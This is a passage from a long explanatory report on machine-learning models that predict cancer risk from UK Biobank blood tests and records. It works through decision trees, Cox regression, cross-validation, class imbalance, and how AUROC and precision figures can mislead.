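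Something similar happened in the liver study. Genetic and metabolomic data made the models more precise among the people with the highest scores, even though genetic data did not change the AUROC. Known cirrhosis is a clearer example. Used alone, it had an AUROC of only 0.57 in UK Biobank, because most people who later developed liver cancer had no cirrhosis diagnosis. But it scored higher than the machine learning models on a measure that gives more weight to how many flagged people develop cancer.

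Routine blood tests are much less informative about breast cancer than about liver cancer, and the ESMO models predicted breast cancer poorly. The leading breast cancer model, BOADICEA, uses family history, hormonal and lifestyle factors, rare variants, breast density and a polygenic score. *A randomized study of 2 risk assessment models for individualized breast cancer risk estimation* cites research in which the polygenic score improved BOADICEA's predictions. Even with polygenic scores, its performance is modest. *CanRisk-GP protocol*, the plan for a trial of the model in general practice, gives an AUROC or C-index of 0.68 to 0.69 in women who are under 50 or premenopausal.

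Family history captures only part of what a polygenic score measures. Two healthy sisters have the same parents and nearly the same family history, but they inherit different sets of variants, and only a genetic test can tell their inherited risks apart. But family history also reflects shared habits, as well as variants that no score yet includes. The news accounts don't report whether the ESMO models used family history as an input. If they did, a small gain from genetic data would mean only that genes added little to what the models could already predict from family history.

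Other missing data could matter as much as genes. Women with dense breast tissue have a higher risk of breast cancer. *Evaluating mammographic density′s contribution to improve a breast cancer risk model* (Mulder, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined what density adds to questionnaire answers and a polygenic score. Measuring density requires a mammogram, so a model built on blood tests and medical history won't include it.

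The case for genetic data is strongest in prostate cancer. According to *Polygenic risk scores in cancer*, a 2026 review, polygenic scores change risk estimates more for prostate cancer than for breast or bowel cancer, and men with the highest scores have two to four times the average risk. *Emerging tools for the early detection of prostate cancer* describes a British study of 66 variants in which the quarter of men with the highest scores accounted for 48% of the cases.

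A British trial, BARCODE1, used such a score to choose which men to screen for prostate cancer (McHugh, Bancroft and colleagues, 2025, *Assessment of a Polygenic Risk Score in Screening for Prostate Cancer*). The researchers calculated scores from saliva for 6,142 men and invited the 745 with the highest scores for a scan and a biopsy, whatever their level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), the protein measured by the usual blood test for this cancer. Of the 468 who had a biopsy, 187 (40%) had prostate cancer. *Advances in Precision Diagnostics and Personalized Therapeutics for Prostate Cancer* notes that selection by PSA would have missed some of these cancers.

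The 40% doesn't show how much the score itself helped, though, because the trial did not offer the same examinations to men with average scores, and many older men have small prostate cancers that never cause them problems. According to the same review, polygenic scores may also work less well for people without European ancestry, because researchers developed most of them using data from Europeans.

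In *Polygenic risk scores for premagnetic resonance imaging risk stratification in men with clinically suspected prostate cancer*, a polygenic score was associated with suspicious scans, with an odds ratio of 1.56, where 1.0 would mean no association. PSA had an odds ratio of 1.17, which could have been due to chance. This comparison may understate how useful PSA is, because a raised PSA is a common reason for suspecting prostate cancer. If most of the men already had high levels, PSA would have done little to distinguish between them.

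UK Biobank's standard blood tests did not include PSA, so the ESMO team had weak blood tests for prostate cancer but a potentially strong genetic score. An average over 20 cancers could easily hide a worthwhile gain from adding that score. The finding that genes add little to routine data is much better supported for liver cancer, at least for middle-aged Europeans and the genetic variants the team tried.

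The evidence on metabolomics is thinner. Although 109 of the 143 measurements in the liver study were associated with later liver cancer, adding them improved the model only slightly. UK Biobank had metabolomic data for only 248,266 people at the time, and a different laboratory method might detect molecules that this one missed. The abstract of *Machine learning predicts hepatocellular carcinoma risk from routine clinical data* describes the routine models as performing "on par with metabolomics and genomics". That result alone would not justify buying the more expensive tests for a hospital that already has the routine blood tests.

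### Useful predictors that are not causes

A low platelet count helps predict liver cancer, but a platelet transfusion would not prevent it, because scarring of the liver both lowers the count and raises the cancer risk. A prediction model can use any measurement that is reliably associated with the cancer, whatever the reason for the association.

An input can measure a cause of cancer and still add little to a model's predictions. Alcohol causes liver cancer, yet the liver models relied less on reported drinking than Clusmann and colleagues expected. They suggest that people had understated how much they drank. Enzyme levels may also have conveyed the same information more reliably. The PNPLA3 variant also helps cause the disease but did not improve the predictions. Researchers therefore cannot tell what a patient should change from a ranking of inputs by their importance to a model.

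This limits Koop's suggestion that the models could guide efforts to lower cancer risk. High blood pressure helped predict liver cancer, probably because it often accompanies obesity and diabetes. Entering a lower blood pressure into the calculator might reduce the score, but that would not mean that blood pressure tablets prevent liver cancer. Similarly, British doctors use a heart disease calculator to decide who should be offered statins. Such calculators also predict cancer, but that is no evidence that statins prevent it. Researchers need a trial, or a study designed to separate causes from associations, to learn whether a treatment lowers the risk.

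### Missing tests and selective testing

UK Biobank aimed to run the same blood tests on all participants. In ordinary care, doctors order a test because something worries them, so the fact that a patient was tested is itself a clue to their health.

Suppose doctors order liver tests for 100 of their 1,000 patients because those 100 look unwell. Ten of the 100 later develop liver cancer, as do nine of the other 900. A model trained on these records could learn that anyone with a liver test has a 10% risk, whatever the result, and anyone without one has a 1% risk. If the practice then starts testing everybody at an annual check-up, the model would assign all 1,000 patients a risk of 10%, although their average risk is 1.9%.

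Researchers must also decide how to handle missing values. Clusmann and colleagues replaced most missing blood values with the group average. This does little harm when few values are missing and the gaps are random, for example because a laboratory lost some samples. It works badly for a heavy drinker whose liver was never tested because he avoids doctors, since the model then receives average liver values for him.

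The team dropped oestradiol and rheumatoid factor measurements from the liver study because more than 400,000 participants had no value for either. For most of these people, the laboratory had run the test but found a level too low to report. Filling the gaps with the average of the reported values would have given hundreds of thousands of people levels that were too high.

In All of Us, the blood results came from participants' visits to hospitals and other providers. The researchers removed measurements from emergency and urgent care, averaged repeated results and excluded people with more than 20 missing values. These steps produce cleaner data but favour people who see doctors often, who tend to be sicker. A healthy person with no blood result on record could not be in the test group.

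Diagnoses have the same weakness, because a record without cirrhosis may belong to a person with a healthy liver or to one whose liver nobody has examined. Known cirrhosis predicted liver cancer with an AUROC of 0.57 in UK Biobank and 0.71 in All of Us. It was a better predictor in All of Us because American doctors had more often recorded cirrhosis before the cancer appeared, not because the disease is more dangerous in America.

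## Training the models and comparing them with standard statistics

After researchers choose the people and the inputs, they use an algorithm to turn the records into a risk model. The news accounts don't report which algorithms the ESMO team used. The final models in *Machine learning predicts hepatocellular carcinoma risk from routine clinical data* are random forests, and van Haag and colleagues also used CatBoost, a gradient boosting program. Random forests and gradient boosting both combine many decision trees.

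### One decision tree, worked by hand

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 people develop a cancer within ten years. The records show each person's age, whether they smoke and their level of the liver enzyme gamma-GT. The algorithm searches for the yes-or-no question that best separates the people who develop cancer from those who don't.

The algorithm compares questions by how mixed the resulting groups are. A common measure of this is Gini impurity, the chance that two people picked at random from a group have different outcomes. If a share p of the group develops cancer, the impurity is 2p(1 − p). For all 1,000 people, 10% of whom develop cancer, it is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Each question splits the people into two groups, and the algorithm averages the impurity of the two, giving the larger group more weight.

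| Question | Cancers among "yes" | Cancers among "no" | Average impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over? | 80 of 400 | 20 of 600 | 0.167 |
| Gamma-GT above 60 units per litre? | 40 of 200 | 60 of 800 | 0.175 |
| Smoker? | 50 of 300 | 50 of 700 | 0.176 |

Splitting by age gives the lowest impurity, so the algorithm does this first. (A real algorithm would also try every other age and enzyme level as a cut-off.) The algorithm then repeats the search within each group. Smoking gives the best second split among the 400 older people, and gamma-GT gives the best one among the 600 younger people.

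| Final group | People | Cancers | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or over, smoker | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| 60 or over, non-smoker | 300 | 40 | 13% |
| Under 60, gamma-GT above 60 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Under 60, gamma-GT 60 or below | 500 | 10 | 2% |

A new patient gets the risk of the group she falls into. This method is easy to follow, but it produces unrealistic jumps in predicted risk. A 59-year-old smoker with normal gamma-GT has a predicted risk of 2%, which rises to 40% on her 60th birthday.

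A single tree also fits its training data too closely if it splits too many times, because the last few splits reflect chance patterns in small groups. *Development and Evaluation of Novel Statistical Methods*, a 2018 study of urine markers for liver cancer, found that a single tree lost considerable accuracy on new patients. A random forest lost only a little, while logistic regression, a standard formula that converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, stayed about as accurate.

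### Forests and boosting

A random forest averages the estimates of many trees. To make the trees differ, the algorithm trains each one on a random sample of the people and considers only a random selection of the inputs at each split. One tree may split at age 57, another at 63, and a third may start with smoking. If five trees give the 59-year-old smoker risks of 2%, 4%, 12%, 26% and 31%, the forest's estimate is 15%. Averaging helps because the trees' accidental errors partly cancel, but it can't remove an error that all the trees share, such as one caused by people understating their drinking.

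In the liver cancer study, Clusmann and colleagues used small forests of 50 trees with at most three successive splits, so no tree sorted people into more than eight groups. They had tried various settings, and these small forests did well even though the dataset was large, probably because it included few cancers. The training centres supplied 415 cases, and each round of training used about four-fifths of them, an average of roughly 40 for each of eight groups. Ten successive splits could produce 1,024 groups, about three times the number of cases in each round.

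Using many decision trees instead of one doesn't necessarily reveal new risk factors. *Comparative evaluation of regression and machine-learning models for hepatocellular carcinoma risk stratification* describes a forest of 1,000 trees trained on 3,251 patients, 299 of whom developed liver cancer. It identified much the same predictors as a single tree had, including high gamma-GT, a low platelet count and low albumin.

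Gradient boosting builds its trees one after another, and each new tree corrects the errors that remain. In the invented example, the algorithm could start by giving all 1,000 people a risk of 10%. That is 30 percentage points too low for older smokers, whose observed risk is 40%. The algorithm adds only a fraction of the first tree's correction, say a tenth, which raises their estimate to 13%. The remaining error is 27 points, so the second tree adds 2.7 points and raises the estimate to 15.7%. Actual programs make these corrections on a different scale that keeps every risk between 0% and 100%.

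The small steps stop any one tree from dominating the prediction. But with enough trees, the algorithm begins to "correct" differences that are due to chance, so researchers usually stop adding trees when predictions for a separate group of people no longer improve.

Neither method was clearly better in the team's earlier work. Clusmann and colleagues found that XGBoost, another boosting program, performed about as well as a random forest. They chose the forest because its results were more consistent, especially when they trained the model on data from fewer people. Van Haag and colleagues also found little difference, although CatBoost did better with demographic data alone and with all types of data together.

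### Cox regression

The standard rival for predicting a future diagnosis is Cox regression, the survival model introduced earlier. It multiplies a reference rate of diagnosis by a factor for each of a person's characteristics:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h(t) is the rate at which people with these characteristics, still free of the cancer at time t, are diagnosed with it. The reference rate h₀(t) applies to someone whose inputs x₁, x₂ and so on are all zero. The software estimates a weight β for each input from the data, and the rate is multiplied by exp(β) when that input goes up by one.

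Suppose smoking has a β of 0.69 and raised gamma-GT a β of 0.41. Smoking doubles the rate, since exp(0.69) is about 2, and raised gamma-GT multiplies it by 1.5. A smoker with raised gamma-GT therefore has three times the rate of a non-smoker of the same age with a normal level. If the non-smoker's rate adds up to 0.02 over ten years, the non-smoker's risk is 1 − exp(−0.02), or 2.0%, and the smoker's is 1 − exp(−0.06), or 5.8%, leaving aside deaths from other causes.

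The basic formula assumes that each extra unit of an input multiplies the rate by the same factor, whatever the person's other characteristics. Trees can do better when this assumption is badly wrong. If risk stays flat until gamma-GT passes 60 and then jumps, a tree can split at 60, while a single β spreads the rise over the whole range. Trees can also capture interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. If raised gamma-GT tripled the rate in smokers but made no difference to anyone else, a tree could split the smokers by gamma-GT and leave the non-smokers together. A statistician can build curves and interactions into a Cox model too, but usually has to specify them in advance.

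Tree-based models rarely outperform a Cox model when risk rises smoothly and each factor acts more or less independently, because they need many splits to approximate an age effect that a Cox model captures with one coefficient. With few cases, each split is also unreliable.

### How often machine learning wins

Published comparisons disagree on whether machine learning outperforms standard statistics. *AI in Hepatology*, a 2024 review, describes two studies in which it did. In one, of 4,242 patients with hepatitis B or C, gradient boosting identified liver cancer with an AUROC of 0.940 and a random forest with 0.923, compared with 0.866 for logistic regression. In the other, of 442 patients with cirrhosis, machine learning also outperformed regression.

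Cox regression performed best in the comparison closest to the ESMO study. *Predicting time-to-first cancer diagnosis across multiple cancer types* describes models with 46 inputs, trained on data from a large American screening trial and tested in UK Biobank. For lung cancer, the Cox model reached a C-index of 0.813, higher than both tree-based methods. This is plausible because lung cancer risk depends so heavily on age and smoking. The Cox model was also a modern version, with a penalty that shrinks weak or redundant weights towards zero.

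In the urine marker study, a random forest beat logistic regression when the researchers tested both within the original data, but its lead narrowed on new patients. These studies are too little evidence to say how often machine learning wins, and researchers who present a new model have good reason to tune it more carefully than the one they compare it with. The studies do show that the ESMO models were far from guaranteed to do better than standard statistics.

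HealthDesk reports that the models' results were "generally" better than those of traditional methods, by amounts that varied by cancer type, so the older methods may have done just as well for some cancers. Neither HealthDesk nor Europa Press names the methods or gives a margin. If the models outperformed a Cox model trained on the same people and inputs, that would be evidence that trees capture patterns regression misses. An improvement over a published risk score would be much less informative because, as in the liver study, it could come partly from extra inputs and from fitting the new models to UK Biobank data. Van Haag and colleagues did not compare their models with a Cox model.

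The label "traditional" isn't clear-cut either. *AI in Hepatology* counts ridge regression, a variant of ordinary regression, as machine learning. DKFZ's Danish models are Cox models, but the researchers used machine learning software to scale them up to millions of people.

### Testing on people the model has not seen

A model nearly always performs better on its training data than on data from other people, so researchers estimate its performance on new people by cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, five parts called folds, train the model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each fold has been used once for testing. They can then compare settings, such as the number of trees, and keep the ones that perform best on average.

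Clusmann's and van Haag's teams kept everyone from the same UK Biobank assessment centre in the same fold, with three or four centres to a fold in the liver study. People from one centre share its equipment and staff, and most use the same local hospitals, where doctors may have their own habits in recording diseases. Assigning people to folds at random would have been easier, but the training and test data would then both have contained people from every centre, so a model could have benefited from local quirks that would be useless elsewhere. Testing on whole centres gives a more realistic estimate of how well a model would work in a new town.

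Cross-validation produces five models. Clusmann and colleagues combined theirs by majority vote, and van Haag and colleagues averaged the scores. Both teams then tested the combined model on data from the held-back Scottish, Welsh and Newcastle centres. The ESMO team also tested its models on people in Scotland and Wales, so it may have split the data the same way, but the news accounts don't describe its cross-validation.

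Filling in missing values can leak information from the test data into the training. Suppose the average gamma-GT is 35 in the training centres and 45 in the test centres, which hold a fifth of the people. Filling every gap with the overall average of 37 gives the model a little information about the test centres. This does hardly any harm, but the harm is much greater if researchers use the later cancer diagnosis to help estimate a missing blood result, because the filled-in value then depends partly on the diagnosis the model is meant to predict.

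To prevent this, researchers work out the rule for filling in missing values from the training folds alone and apply it unchanged to the test fold. Van Haag and colleagues used multiple imputation by chained equations, which predicts each missing number from the person's other numbers and goes through the inputs repeatedly to improve the estimates. They filled in values only in the training data and ruled out negative values, which are physically impossible.

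Choosing the inputs can cause a similar leak. Clusmann and colleagues selected diagnosis codes partly because they were associated with liver cancer in UK Biobank. If that analysis included the Scottish and Welsh participants, the results for those participants are slightly too good. This would not affect the tests in the American All of Us data.

### Cancers that affect fewer than one person in a hundred

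Only 90 people in the liver study's British test group, about one in 1,000, had the cancer. A model that predicted "no cancer" for everybody would be right 99.9% of the time but would be useless. An algorithm trained only to minimise wrong answers may produce a model close to this.

One remedy is to train on a sample with a larger share of cases. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based prediction of hepatocellular carcinoma risk in steatotic liver disease*, used Korean health screening records of people with signs of a fatty liver. They kept three people without liver cancer for each person with it, and drew the sample repeatedly so that they didn't depend on a single selection of people without the cancer. Another remedy is to keep everyone but make each missed case count for more during training.

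Both remedies inflate the predicted risks. If one person in 1,000 develops the cancer and researchers keep only 3 of every 999 healthy people, the cancer affects a quarter of the training sample. The model's odds (the chance of cancer divided by the chance of no cancer) are then 333 times too high. Multiplying them by 3/999 corrects this. A predicted risk of 50% (odds of 1) becomes about 0.3% (odds of 1/333). The correction doesn't change the AUROC.

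The scores in the liver study are not probabilities. The 15-input model gave UK Biobank participants who never developed liver cancer an average score of 0.33, and those who did an average of 0.62. If these were probabilities, the typical healthy participant would have had a one-in-three chance of a disease that about one in 1,000 developed. A likely reason is that the cancer cases were given extra weight during training.

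### Choosing among 500 models

Training a model of this kind takes little computing time. Each one in the liver study took between ten minutes and two hours on an ordinary workstation, so a single machine could train 500 in six weeks at most. Researchers can be misled when they compare the results, because luck usually contributes to the highest test score.

Suppose researchers train several models for one cancer, and each has a true AUROC of 0.70. When they test the models on a limited number of cases, each model's measured AUROC will be somewhat above or below 0.70. The table shows the measured AUROC to expect from the highest-scoring model if these errors are independent and nearly all the people tested are healthy.

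| Models tested | Best AUROC with 90 cases | Best AUROC with 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 25 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 500 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

The ESMO team trained about 25 models per cancer on average, so the third row is the most relevant. With 90 cases, a researcher who picked the best-scoring model and reported its test result would overstate its AUROC by 0.06. Real models for the same cancer share most of their data and are tested on the same people, so their errors are similar and the overstatement is smaller. It is also small for common cancers, as the last column shows, so the best result should be trusted least for rare ones.

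The main safeguard is to choose the best model by cross-validation and then test it once on people whose data were not used in the choice. Van Haag and colleagues, however, decided to continue with routine data partly because that combination had done best in the held-back British centres, so those centres were no longer a fully independent test of it. This probably did little harm, since most of the combinations had scored about the same and the team later tested its reduced models on American and Japanese data.

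Researchers can also limit the number of choices. Clusmann and colleagues used the same forest settings for all 20 versions of their liver model, so that no version benefited from extra tuning. When they compared AUROCs, they required stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grew. Under the simplest rule of this kind, the Bonferroni correction, a team making 25 comparisons divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 25 and accepts only differences with a p-value below 0.002. A full paper on the ESMO study should also report the results of all 500 or so models, including the poor ones, so that readers can see whether the best are clearly better than the rest.

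Selection could also affect the ESMO study's AUROC of 0.83, because the composite outcome covered the cancers that routine data could predict. If the team chose those cancers using the same people on whom it measured the AUROC, the figure is too high, because cancers that the model predicted well by chance were more likely to be included. Choosing them by cross-validation in the training data would have avoided this bias. The news accounts don't report when or how the team chose the cancers.

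## Measuring how well the models rank people by risk

The ESMO team's main result is an AUROC of 0.83 at 15 years, which means its model ranked a future patient above a healthy participant about 83% of the time. According to Europa Press, this result is for a composite outcome that includes only those of the 20 cancers whose risk could be estimated from routine clinical data. It may therefore exclude ovarian, breast and cervical cancer, which the models predicted less well.

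### What a composite can hide

When researchers use one score for several cancers and compare every case with the same healthy people, the combined AUROC is the average of the separate cancers' AUROCs, weighted by number of cases. The most common cancers therefore affect it most. The numbers below are invented.

| Cancer | Cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Lung | 3,000 | 0.85 |
| Oesophagus | 600 | 0.78 |
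| Liver | 400 | 0.80 |
| These three together | 4,000 | 0.83 |
| Cancers the score barely predicts | 8,000 | 0.60 |
| All of the above | 12,000 | 0.68 |

The AUROC of 0.83 overstates how well the score ranks people for liver and oesophageal cancer, because three-quarters of the cases in that figure are lung cancers. Counting the 8,000 other cancers lowers the same model's AUROC to 0.68.

*Repurposing cardiovascular disease prediction models for cancer* (2026), a University College London study of heart disease calculators, reports a C-index of only 0.63 for cancer of any type. The calculators did better on lung, liver and bile duct, kidney and urinary tract, laryngeal, and stomach and oesophageal cancers, with C-indexes between 0.70 and 0.81. A team that counted only those cancers could have reported a much better result with the same calculators.

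A composite also gives a doctor little idea of what to do next. A high score for "lung, liver or oesophageal cancer" doesn't show whether the patient needs a chest scan, a liver ultrasound or an endoscopy, so the clinic would need a separate score for each cancer.

### Why some cancers are easier to predict

The news accounts give no performance figures for individual cancers. Europa Press calls the results promising for lung, oesophageal and liver cancer, and HealthDesk calls performance for the same three "particularly high". Both describe the results for ovarian, breast and cervical cancer as more limited. Including the two blood cancers whose predictions weakened over time, the accounts describe results for eight of the 20 cancers. Neither outlet mentions how the models did for bowel or prostate cancer, two of the most common.

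The three cancers with promising results have strong causes that show up in routine data. Smoking causes most lung cancers, and patients can usually say whether and how much they have smoked. Smoking and heavy drinking raise the risk of one of the two main types of oesophageal cancer, and obesity and long-term acid reflux raise the risk of the other. Liver cancer usually develops in a liver that is already damaged, and standard blood tests can detect that damage.

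Routine data contain much less about the causes of the other three:

- **Cervical cancer** almost always follows a lasting infection with human papillomavirus, which standard blood tests don't detect. Screening also finds and removes abnormal tissue before it turns into cancer, so a woman's risk depends heavily on whether she attends.
- **Ovarian cancer** is less common in women who have had several pregnancies or taken the contraceptive pill for years, but neither fact separates women very sharply. Harmful BRCA variants have a much larger effect, but few women carry one.
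- **Breast cancer** affects many women with no obvious risk factor, and two of the best predictors, breast density and inherited variants, are missing from ordinary blood results and diagnoses.

Sex may also explain part of the difference. Suppose a rare cancer is three times as common in men as in women. In a population with equal numbers of each, ranking every man above every woman would give an AUROC of about 0.63. Oesophageal and liver cancer are both considerably more common in men, so sex alone accounts for some of the AUROC of a model for either cancer. Researchers should test a model for ovarian cancer only on women, in which case sex can't raise its AUROC.

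Other teams found a similar order with different data. *Multi-cancer risk stratification based on national health data* (Jung, Holm and colleagues, 2022) describes the Danish registry models for 20 cancers that DKFZ announced two years later. In Denmark the models did best for liver cancer, with a C-index of 0.91, and worst for cervical cancer, with 0.66. On UK Biobank data, lung cancer scored highest with 0.78 and cervical cancer was again lowest with 0.55, barely better than chance. The language model system that Truveta describes, which estimated one-year risk for 15 cancers from American patient records, also did best for liver cancer, followed closely by lung cancer. The pattern in the ESMO results therefore probably reflects differences between the diseases more than anything specific to the team's models.

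### How much of the ranking is just age

A doctor can rank patients fairly well without a model, because older people get more cancer. Suppose a population consists of 500 people aged 45, with a 2% risk of cancer, and 500 people aged 65, with a 12% risk. Of the younger people, 10 develop cancer and 490 don't. Of the older people, 60 do and 440 don't.

Pairing each of the 70 people who develop cancer with each of the 930 who don't gives 65,100 pairs. Ranking people by age alone gives the following results for these pairs.

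| Person who develops cancer | Person who doesn't | Pairs | Ranking by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 45 | 29,400 | correct |
| 45 | 65 | 4,400 | wrong |
| 65 | 65 | 26,400 | tie |
| 45 | 45 | 4,900 | tie |

A tie counts as half a correct pair. The total is 45,050 correct pairs out of 65,100, which gives an AUROC of 0.69. Age alone produces a fairly good AUROC, but it can't help a doctor tell which of two 65-year-olds is at higher risk.

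Now suppose researchers add blood tests, and the new model ranks people of the same age with an AUROC of 0.65 while still placing every 65-year-old above every 45-year-old. The overall AUROC rises to 0.76, but most of the model's advantage over chance comes from age. The relevant figure for a clinic that has decided to examine only people in their sixties is 0.65.

The Danish models had an average C-index of 0.81 across the 20 cancers. When Jung and colleagues compared each person who developed a cancer only with people of the same sex and age, the average fell to 0.59, with a range from 0.54 to 0.74. For ovarian cancer, the models did not clearly predict risk better than age and sex alone. EMBL's *Predicting cancer risk on the basis of national health data* reports the 0.81 as 81% agreement between the predictions and the time when people developed cancer, which a reader could easily mistake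 for the share of correct predictions.

The age range of the people tested matters for the same reason. The Danish test included everyone from 16 to 75, and it is easy to rank a 20-year-old's cancer risk below a 70-year-old's. In UK Biobank, where the researchers tested only people aged 50 to 75, the average C-index was 0.66. Most of the drop came from the narrower age range, since the models performed about as well in UK Biobank as among Danes of similar age.

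This comparison somewhat favours the ESMO study. Its participants were aged 40 to 69 when they joined UK Biobank, so age helped the models less than it would in a test on all adults. An AUROC of 0.83 over 15 years is therefore more impressive than it would have been in the Danish population. But the ESMO team also trained its models on UK Biobank data, and it had blood test results, which the Danish models lacked.

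A model with a modest C-index among people of the same age may order most of them poorly and still identify a small group at unusually high risk. Jung and colleagues found that the 1% of people with the highest scores for each cancer developed it, on average, at nearly twice the rate expected from their age and sex. The rate was about four times the expected rate for liver cancer and about five times for thyroid cancer.

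The most useful information also changes with age. EMBL reports that family history was most informative for people under 45, while earlier illnesses were more informative for older people. An average over all ages could hide both patterns.

### What a fair test would report

The ESMO team could show what their models add by training a simple model on age, sex and smoking, testing it on the same people and reporting the difference in AUROC for each cancer. The team's liver cancer study suggests that such a simple model can perform well. Demographics and lifestyle alone gave an AUROC of 0.80 there, although those inputs included more than age, sex and smoking. If a similar model already reached 0.80 for the ESMO composite, the blood tests and diagnoses would have added only 0.03, compared with 0.13 if it reached 0.70.

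The team could also report the AUROC within five-year age bands. For rare cancers, a single band may contain too few cases for a reliable figure. Researchers can then compare each case only with people of the same age and sex and combine the results across all ages, as Jung and colleagues did.

For lung cancer, results among smokers and former smokers would be just as important. A model can get a high AUROC by ranking smokers above people who have never smoked, which a doctor can do by asking patients whether they have smoked. Lung screening programmes already select people by age and smoking history. To improve on these rules, a model must identify which smokers are most likely to develop cancer, or find people at similar risk whom the rules exclude.

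### Rare cancers and the precision-recall curve

Even a model that passes these tests can be hard to use for a rare cancer. The AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the percentage of future cases a model flags against the percentage of healthy people it flags by mistake as the threshold falls. Flagging 10% of healthy people therefore looks the same on the curve whether healthy people outnumber cancer cases by nine to one or by 999 to one.

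A precision-recall curve, which plots positive predictive value (precision) against sensitivity (recall), shows the difference. The table shows an invented model with an AUROC of 0.83 at three thresholds. It assumes that scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for people who develop the cancer and one for people who don't.

| Recall | Healthy people flagged | Precision if 1 in 10 develop the cancer | If 1 in 100 do | If 1 in 1,000 do |
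|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 1% | 65% | 14% | 1.6% |
| 53% | 10% | 37% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 86% | 40% | 19% | 2% | 0.2% |

The first two columns and the AUROC are the same for all three cancers. But at the middle threshold, more than a third of people flagged for the most common cancer develop it, compared with one in 200 of those flagged for the rarest. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold for one cancer. It usually falls from left to right, because finding more cases means flagging people with lower scores.

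Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it. Unlike the AUROC, this area has no fixed value for chance, so it is informative only alongside the frequency of the cancer. If one person in 1,000 develops the cancer, flagging people at random gives a precision of 0.1% at every threshold and an area of about 0.001. An area of 0.02 would then be 20 times the chance value. For a cancer that affects one person in ten, chance gives an area of about 0.1, so 0.02 would be worse than flagging people at random.

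The choice of people for the test can also distort precision. If a quarter of the people in the test sample have the cancer, a model's precision will be far higher than in a clinic where one in 1,000 do, even though its AUROC stays the same. Combining several cancers into one outcome has a similar effect, because more people develop any one of them than a particular one. The most useful graph for the ESMO models would show precision and recall for each cancer separately, among people chosen without regard to their later diagnosis.

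### Heart disease calculators and QCancer

The University College London study is a good benchmark for the ESMO models because it also used UK Biobank and predicted risk over many years. The researchers used a fifth of the UK Biobank data to adjust the four heart disease calculators, which include QRISK3, and then estimated ten-year cancer risk for everyone else. They also tested the calculators on British general practice records, where the typical C-index was 0.01 higher.

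HDR UK announced that the calculators predicted several cancers as well as they predicted heart disease, or better. That is true, but their C-index for heart disease in UK Biobank was only 0.71 to 0.74, which is a moderate standard. More strikingly, they scored between 0.70 and 0.81 for the groups that include lung, liver and oesophageal cancer, for which the ESMO results were promising. After age, the most influential inputs were smoking and blood pressure. Calculators not designed for cancer can therefore come fairly close to the ESMO figure for some cancers, though the two studies did not measure the same thing.

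QCancer, the specialist cancer calculator that they roughly matched, is a set of British risk models built on general practice records. Jung and colleagues had earlier found that the AUROCs of their Danish models looked similar to QCancer's for the ten cancers that both covered. The three approaches, which used general practice records, hospital diagnoses and heart disease risk factors, therefore performed about equally well, probably because they share much of the same information about age, smoking and general health.

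Other versions of QCancer, published in 2025, estimate the chance that a patient already has an undiagnosed cancer, using symptoms, medical history and, in one version, a blood count and liver tests. A high AUROC for these versions would therefore not be a reason to prefer them to the ESMO models for long-term prediction.

### Patient records against screening rules

Most AUROCs don't show whether a model would choose people better than the rules doctors already use. Park, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this for eight cancers in *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection*, using the All of Us data. For each cancer, they trained a gradient boosting model on patients' recorded diagnoses up to a year before the cancer diagnosis, leaving out age and sex. They compared each model with rules such as "has smoked and is aged 50 to 80", having the model choose the same number of people as the rule.

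The study's main measure was lift, which is precision divided by the frequency of the cancer in the whole group. A lift of 5 means the cancer is five times as common among the people chosen as in the whole group. Multiplying the lift by the share of people chosen gives the share of all cases of the cancer found among them, which is easier to interpret. The table gives this share for five of the comparisons, calculated from the paper's rounded figures.

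| Cancer and rule | People chosen | Cancers found by the rule | Cancers found by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreas: carries a high-risk gene variant | 1% | 5% | 15% |
| Liver: has hepatitis B or C, or cirrhosis | 3% | 48% | 67% |
| Lung: has smoked and is aged 50–80 | 23% | 60% | 66% |
| Breast: aged 40–74 | 64% | 84% | 92% |
| Bowel: aged 45 or over | 64% | 89% | 88% |

Park and colleagues report in their abstract that the models concentrated cancer cases three to six times as well as traditional risk factors. That is true for some weaker factors, such as a family history of any cancer, and for gene variants that few people carry. Against the age and smoking rules for lung, breast and bowel cancer, the models were at most about 10% better. This is partly because a rule that selects 64% of people can't have a lift above 1.56, even if it finds every cancer, so a model has little room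 to beat it.

The result for pancreatic cancer is more encouraging because no general screening programme exists for it. Selecting people with either the gene variants or a high model score produced a group containing 3% of the population, with a lift of 6.74. That group would include about 20% of the cancers, compared with 5% among carriers alone, though it is three times as large as the carrier group.

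The breast cancer model's result looks better than it should. Among the model's most important inputs were "carcinoma in situ of the breast", a very early growth that hasn't spread, and "acquired absence of breast", which usually means a mastectomy. Some women with these entries may have already had breast cancer, with the original diagnosis missing from the data or entered late. The model would then be identifying former patients rather than predicting a first cancer. Park and colleagues took the finding as a warning to check cancer diagnoses and their dates.

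The team also used one comparison group of 211,279 people for all the cancers, instead of separate groups of men and women. This inflates the AUROC for any cancer that mainly affects one sex. If half of the comparison group are women, a model that can only identify men from their diagnoses has an AUROC of 0.75 for prostate cancer. Using diagnoses alone, the models reached 0.90 for prostate cancer and 0.81 for breast cancer, but only 0.59 for stomach cancer. The weaker ESMO result for breast cancer is consistent with these figures, because a high AUROC is harder to reach when a model is tested only on women.

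Park and colleagues also tried two foundation models, which learn general patterns from millions of patient histories before researchers adapt them to a particular task. The better one, MOTOR, predicted pancreatic cancer three years before diagnosis with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for gradient boosting. But MOTOR also had laboratory results, which the gradient boosting model did not, and these may explain part of its advantage. Adding laboratory results to the other foundation model, CEHR-GPT, hardly changed its performance. The researchers suspect that the patients' diagnoses, drugs and procedures already contained much of the same information. This may be why blood tests mattered much more in the ESMO study, where UK Biobank had tested volunteers whether or not a doctor suspected anything.

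### Why the AUROCs cannot be ranked

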